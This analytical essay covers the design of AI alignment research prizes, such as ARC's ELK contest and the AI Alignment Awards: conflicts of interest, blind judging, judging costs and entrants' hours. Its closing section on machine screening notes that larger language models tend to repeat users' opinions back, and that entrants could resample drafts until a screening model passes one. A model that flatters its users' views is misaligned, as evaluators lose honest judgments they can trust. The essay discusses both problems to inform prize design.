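Sponsors have dealt with conflicts of interest in several ways, mostly by withholding money. ARC couldn't pay Karnofsky, who sat on its board, but its judges still assessed his proposals, even though he helped to oversee their organisation. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives the amount his proposals would have earned. Withholding the money kept charitable funds from going to ARC's own board, but the published figure still gave him recognition. That recognition did other entrants little harm, because ARC paid for every proposal that met its standard, so one person's success didn't take a prize from another.

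Allowing insiders to enter matters more when a contest has a fixed number of winners, because an insider who wins takes somebody else's place. The Worldviews Contest had a fixed number, and Schukraft and Favaloro barred Open Philanthropy's employees and their immediate families from entering.

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards excluded Perez from his team's payment but didn't reduce the total. If the shares were equal, each of his three co-authors received $2,000 instead of $1,500, so they gained slightly from his conflict of interest. Perez was still named among the winners, and for an established researcher that recognition may well be worth more than the $1,500. When the contest opened, the organisers thanked five advisers by name, but not Perez, so other entrants would have learned of his role only with the results.

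ALTER's rule, which barred anyone it employed or supported, avoids conflicts of interest more clearly, but in a field with few funders it would exclude good work. Schukraft disclosed that Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute nine months before giving it a separate $75,000 award. None of the grant money was specifically for the forecasting tournament that earned the award. The award was only about 1.2% of the grants, so it seems unlikely to be a disguised subsidy. A rule like ALTER's would have excluded what Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views. The disclosure at least lets readers judge for themselves whether the award was fair.

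### What hiding names changes

Judges can also favour people they have no formal connection with because they have heard of them. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested this in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, using papers submitted to a computer science conference. Four reviewers read each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations.

Reviewers who saw the names were more likely than blind reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors, with odds 1.63 times as high. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a blind reviewer would recommend a paper 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 1.63 raises the chance to about 29%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to about 34%.

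Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *Nobel and Novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the other author's, and some saw neither. The share recommending rejection was 23% with the laureate's name, 48% with no name and 65% with the unknown author's name. All the reviewers were given the same paper, so its quality can't explain the difference. But the study used only one paper, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate.

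Newcomers, whom most alignment prizes wanted to attract, therefore have the most to gain from blind grading. But the AI Alignment Awards withdrew the rules that had promised it. Open Philanthropy limited it to the first screening and strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays on the EA Forum or LessWrong, so judges could have read many of the essays with names and other people's comments attached before choosing winners. ARC asked entrants to share a Google document, which would normally show whose account it came from, and discussed proposals with them by email.

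ARC wanted entrants' names because it hoped to find people to work with. It could have collected names and still kept the judging anonymous by having one person handle the correspondence and show the judges only anonymous copies until they had decided. This would be less effective in a small field, where judges can often recognise a regular contributor's ideas or vocabulary. Anonymity also doesn't help an entry that judges dislike for its content. Removing the name doesn't make an idea more familiar, and a judge who thinks only a scientific revolution will solve alignment can tell from the first page that an entrant disagrees.

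## What does judging cost, and who pays?

Hiding entrants' names, adding a second judge or explaining each verdict would make these prizes fairer, but each takes time, and the judges were mostly researchers with other work to do. Entrants probably spent far more time than the judges, and most won nothing.

### The judges' hours

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the ELK contest, it took on more work than it needed to. Besides judging finished proposals, it promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the comments, however "dumb", and to reply to rough outlines sent by email. More than a hundred comments followed, and ARC had only two researchers at the time.

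Only 30 of the 197 proposals arrived before 14 January 2022, so about 167 (85%) came in the last month or so. This rush may be one reason ARC's standards shifted between the two halves of the contest, though ARC did not explain the shift.

ARC published no count of judging hours with its results. If each proposal took one to three hours to read, discuss and check against the list of counterexamples, the 197 proposals would have taken 197 to 591 hours. Split between two people, that is about two and a half to seven and a half forty-hour weeks each, not counting the questions and the outlines. One hour seems plausible for a proposal that repeated a familiar idea, but a vague one that required an exchange of emails could easily have taken more than three.

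In a smaller contest, students competed to write clear explanations of existing alignment research. The organiser, at Berkeley, estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on it, with about 70 more from everybody else. Those hours covered advertising and fundraising as well as scoring. There were 48 entries, each scored by two of the five judges, so the contest took about three hours of work per entry. The organiser advised others to allow more time for judging than they expected to need. The explanations were probably easier to judge than ELK proposals, because a judge can compare an explanation with the original research.

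At an assumed $100 an hour, ARC's judging would have cost between $20,000 and $59,000, compared with $274,000 in prizes. That estimate understates the burden on ARC, which couldn't easily have hired anyone else to do the work. In the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had taken a week off to enter wrote that very few people could run such a contest. The manager assumed ARC's team would soon go back to its research, and thought this was justified.

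That helps explain why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published summaries rather than the full set of proposals, and did not go back over its mistakes. It also planned to stop evaluating proposals after 15 February, although *ELK First Round Contest Winners* invited people to email later ideas that seemed promising, which ARC "might consider". Reopening a quarter of the verdicts for an hour each would have taken about 50 hours, and an appeal would have helped entrants much more than it helped ARC.

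### The organisers' burden

The AI Alignment Prize had no organisation behind it. When a reader asked about donating to it tax-efficiently, one of the organisers replied, "it's just us".

The organisers gave what feedback they could. In their calls for the second and third rounds, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they might comment on early entries, but that there could be too many. After only 12 people took part in the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) promised to try to comment on every early entry to the fourth. One of the organisers also wrote a post summarising the feedback they had typically given in the first round, which took little effort and could help people who had received none.

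Other readers did little of this work for the judges. In the comments on the first results, one person wrote that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money. Another wished they had commented more, but said the entries were so long and serious that a useful reply took a solid block of time.

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize, a commenter who still thought it a good use of money wrote that the main cost was time. A reader asked whether this meant the judges' time, the commenter's or the participants', and got no direct answer. The prize's LessWrong index page lists two bottlenecks, the organisers' time and a lack of prestige. The organisers were also the judges, so they may not have seen much difference between organising time and judging time.

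The AI Alignment Awards had separate judges, but running the contest still produced mistakes. Besides the conflicting word limits, the old rules allowed one entry per person on each topic while the website allowed several. The old rules also gave a deadline of 1 December, which the organisers corrected to 1 March when a reader asked and later extended to 1 May 2023. Anyone who had read only the old rules would have had to rush an essay or give up, although the contest eventually ran five months past that date. Extensions help people who haven't started more than those who have already given up a holiday to finish on time.

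The withdrawn rules could also have been expensive. They promised at least $1,000 to every essay that reached the second round, up to a total of $500,000. Student graders would have decided which essays advanced, so lenient grading would have cost the sponsor more. The organisers eventually gave only five or six honourable mentions of $1,000.

The cost of the organisers' own work is hard to determine because Open Philanthropy's description of its grant gives only the total. Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 over 18 months for the shutdown contest, which awarded $43,000 to winners and honourable mentions. If the grant covered only that contest, $32,000 remained for running it. If the grant also covered the goal misgeneralization awards, $8,000 or $9,000 remained, which isn't much for a year and a half of advertising, correspondence and judging.

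### What entrants spent

Karnofsky warned that most people would spend over half their time on ELK working out the rules. Several entrants and researchers later posted their hours, and the hours they reported support his estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report but did not work at ARC, estimated that she would have needed about ten hours to read the finished report, ask questions and find the beginnings of an idea, and another ten to turn it into a proposal. She put her chance of winning $5,000 at about 50%, or an expected $125 an hour, with some chance of a larger prize. But she had spent about 100 hours on the report and often talked to Christiano, so few entrants could have expected to do as well.

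An ARC employee thought that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours. They expected many existing alignment researchers to do it in less than an hour. Entering could therefore take newcomers far longer than established researchers, even though the contest existed largely to find newcomers.

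ARC paid nothing for 141 of the 197 proposals. If each of those took 20 hours, entrants did 2,820 hours of unpaid work, or about 70 forty-hour weeks. That is nearly five times the highest figure in the illustration for ARC's judging. The estimate is probably too high, because people who sent several proposals had to read the report only once, but even half of it would be more than twice the judging figure.

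Not all of this was a loss. The manager who took a week off thought the first three days were well spent but was less sure about the last one or two. Another participant described going down what seemed to be "blind alleys" but had learned some basic machine learning. Karnofsky said that much of his own 20 to 30 hours felt like leisure. A student who enters to learn may be content to lose, but someone who needs the money isn't compensated for a failed attempt.

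ARC's option to close the contest early protected its researchers from having to judge too many entries, but it also discouraged at least one potential entrant. ARC had first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, and said it might stop sooner if it received more than it expected. One reader of the announcement became much more hesitant, because they could only work on the problem in pieces over a couple of weeks and feared the contest would close before they finished. They said a firm deadline, even one the following Friday, might have persuaded them to squeeze it in. ARC ended up keeping the contest open until mid-February, which would have given them plenty of time.

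Others worried about wasting the judges' time. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies after two hours of reading, but didn't feel comfortable submitting them because they had come so easily. ARC replied that it would like to see them.

A member of the LessWrong team guessed that a winning entry for the AI Alignment Prize would take about a month, and did not try because they had a job. A month's work for a chance at $5,000 makes sense mainly for someone already paid to do the same research, so the employers and grant-makers of many winners had paid most of the cost of the winning work. One reader suggested two prizes, one to bring prestige to the field and one for people without funding. The second would be reduced by any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. This would send the money to the people who bore the cost,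 but the organisers, who were already short of time, would have had to check everybody's finances.

### Ways to judge more cheaply

The obvious way to save senior judges' time is to have junior people read everything first. If senior judges spend two hours on each of 197 proposals, they need 394 hours in all. If junior screeners first spend half an hour on each and pass on 40%, the senior judges read only 79, which takes 158 hours. This saves 236 hours of senior judges' time and takes about 99 hours of the screeners' time.

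The saving depends on how many good proposals the screeners miss. If 32 of the proposals deserve a prize and the screeners wrongly reject 15% of those, about five good entries never reach an expert. The senior judges could check for such mistakes by reading a random 20 of the 118 rejected proposals, which would take 40 hours. If five of the 118 were good, the judges would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one. The check would be worthwhile because outsiders can't see the screeners' mistakes and entrants can't appeal.

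Holtman thought it "a bit strange" to expect progress from 500-word essays that students would judge first, and warned that calling this a research contest might offend researchers. Akash, one of the organisers, explained that a promising short entry was often only a first step, and Holtman replied that this made the contest look less weird and more useful.

Word limits save judges a lot of reading. At 500 words each, the 118 entries to the AI Alignment Awards come to 59,000 words. One person could read them in about four hours at 250 words a minute. The Worldviews Contest had no official limit, but the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page gives 5,000 words as the point where length became a drawback. At 5,000 words each, its 135 essays would have taken about 45 hours to read once.

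A short length limit works for ideas the judges already partly know, but entrants with unfamiliar ideas need room to define terms and answer the first objections. The limit may therefore exclude the kind of originality these prizes were meant to find. The AI Alignment Awards let entrants attach supporting material, which avoided some of that loss but gave the judges more to read.

ARC's rule that a published counterexample applied to all later entries moved work from the judges to the entrants. Suppose ten people are each ten hours into proposals that share one idea. If ARC spends two hours publishing a counterexample, it avoids judging ten similar proposals, but the entrants have to repair or abandon a total of 100 hours of work. They are still better off than if they had finished and then lost, and everyone else learns something useful about the problem from the post. The rule is fair if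 ARC posts quickly, but a busy judge is likely to post late.

Giving fewer, larger awards saves judges less time than it seems to, because they still have to read every entry to find the best ones. It does spare them the decisions about the smallest awards, such as which entries deserved ARC's 24 honourable mentions. Those cost $24,000, or 9% of the total. But if ARC had divided the $274,000 among five winners, 192 proposals would have earned nothing, and choosing the wrong fifth winner would have cost a better entrant about $55,000. When ARC wrongly gave an entrant an honourable mention instead of a prize, the entrant usually lost $4,000.

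A reader of the AI Alignment Prize's last announcement proposed holding the prize only once every two years. This would cut the organisers' work without making any single verdict worse. But a student who finished an entry in the first month would have to wait almost two years for a decision, and might have left the field by then.

### When an entry costs nothing to write

Until recently, the hours needed to write an entry helped limit how many weak ones judges had to read, since few people would write up an ELK proposal without some hope that it was good. Language models have weakened that limit by making entries faster to write. ARC's contest closed about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI Alignment Awards stayed open for five months after the release, but the organisers did not report how many entries were written by language models.

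One of their winning papers is some evidence that, by the time it was written, machines could produce text that people would accept. Perez and his colleagues had language models write test questions, and the summary published by the AI Alignment Awards reports that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) agreed with 90% to 100% of the models' labels for the answers, sometimes more than with the labels in comparable sets that people had written. This doesn't show that a model could win such a contest, because a short question with a definite answer is much easier to write than a new training method, and crowdworkers aren't alignment experts. But even a weak entry can use up a judge's time.

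Suppose a sponsor pays $5,000 for every proposal that meets its standard, as ARC did, and the judges wrongly pass 1% of worthless ones. A worthless entry then earns $50 on average. Nobody would spend 20 hours writing one for that, but somebody who can generate one in a minute has a reason to send as many as the rules allow. Judging a thousand of them at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, and the sponsor would pay about $50,000 for ten bad proposals. If the total prize money were fixed, the sponsor would lose nothing extra, but the mistaken awards would leave less for people who had done real work.

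Limiting each person to one entry helps only if the organisers can tell whether two names belong to different people. A refundable deposit would work better. Entrants could pay $60 and get it back if a screener judged their entry a serious attempt. Sending worthless entries would then lose money, as long as the screener caught nearly all of them. But a deposit would put off some students, and an entrant with an unusual idea would risk losing the $60 as well as the prize.

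Sponsors could also talk to the likely winners. Half-hour interviews about each of ARC's 56 winning proposals would have taken 28 hours, and someone who had pasted in a model's output would struggle to answer a new counterexample. Whether it matters who had the idea depends on the purpose of the prize. A sponsor that wants to hire researchers needs to know. If the entry is a theorem that anyone can check, like Snyder's, a machine's proof is as useful as a person's.

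The sponsor could use a language model instead of students for the first screening, which would make a thousand entries cheap to read. But a model that gives every entrant the same test is easier to fool than a person. If it wrongly passes 5% of weak drafts, an entrant with access to the same model can privately generate and test drafts until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average, and submit only that one. Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make this harder, but entrants would no longer know the standard they had to meet. Larger models also tend to repeat a user's opinions back, so a model that knows what the sponsor believes might favour entries that agree.

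A sponsor should at least test a machine judge on entries that experts have already judged, and report separately how many of the winners and how many of the other entries it accepts. Overall agreement can mislead, since a model that rejected every ELK proposal would agree with ARC 72% of the time while missing all 56 that won something. ARC admitted that its own decisions were fuzzy, so a disagreement wouldn't show whether the model or ARC had made the mistake.

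Machine screening is safer when the model has to give a reason that a person can check. With a list of counterexamples like ARC's, the model could name the one that defeats a proposal and explain how, and a judge could confirm or overrule it. At five minutes each, a judge would need about 83 hours to check a thousand rejections. Entries for which the model found no counterexample would still need a full reading, including any it had failed to understand.
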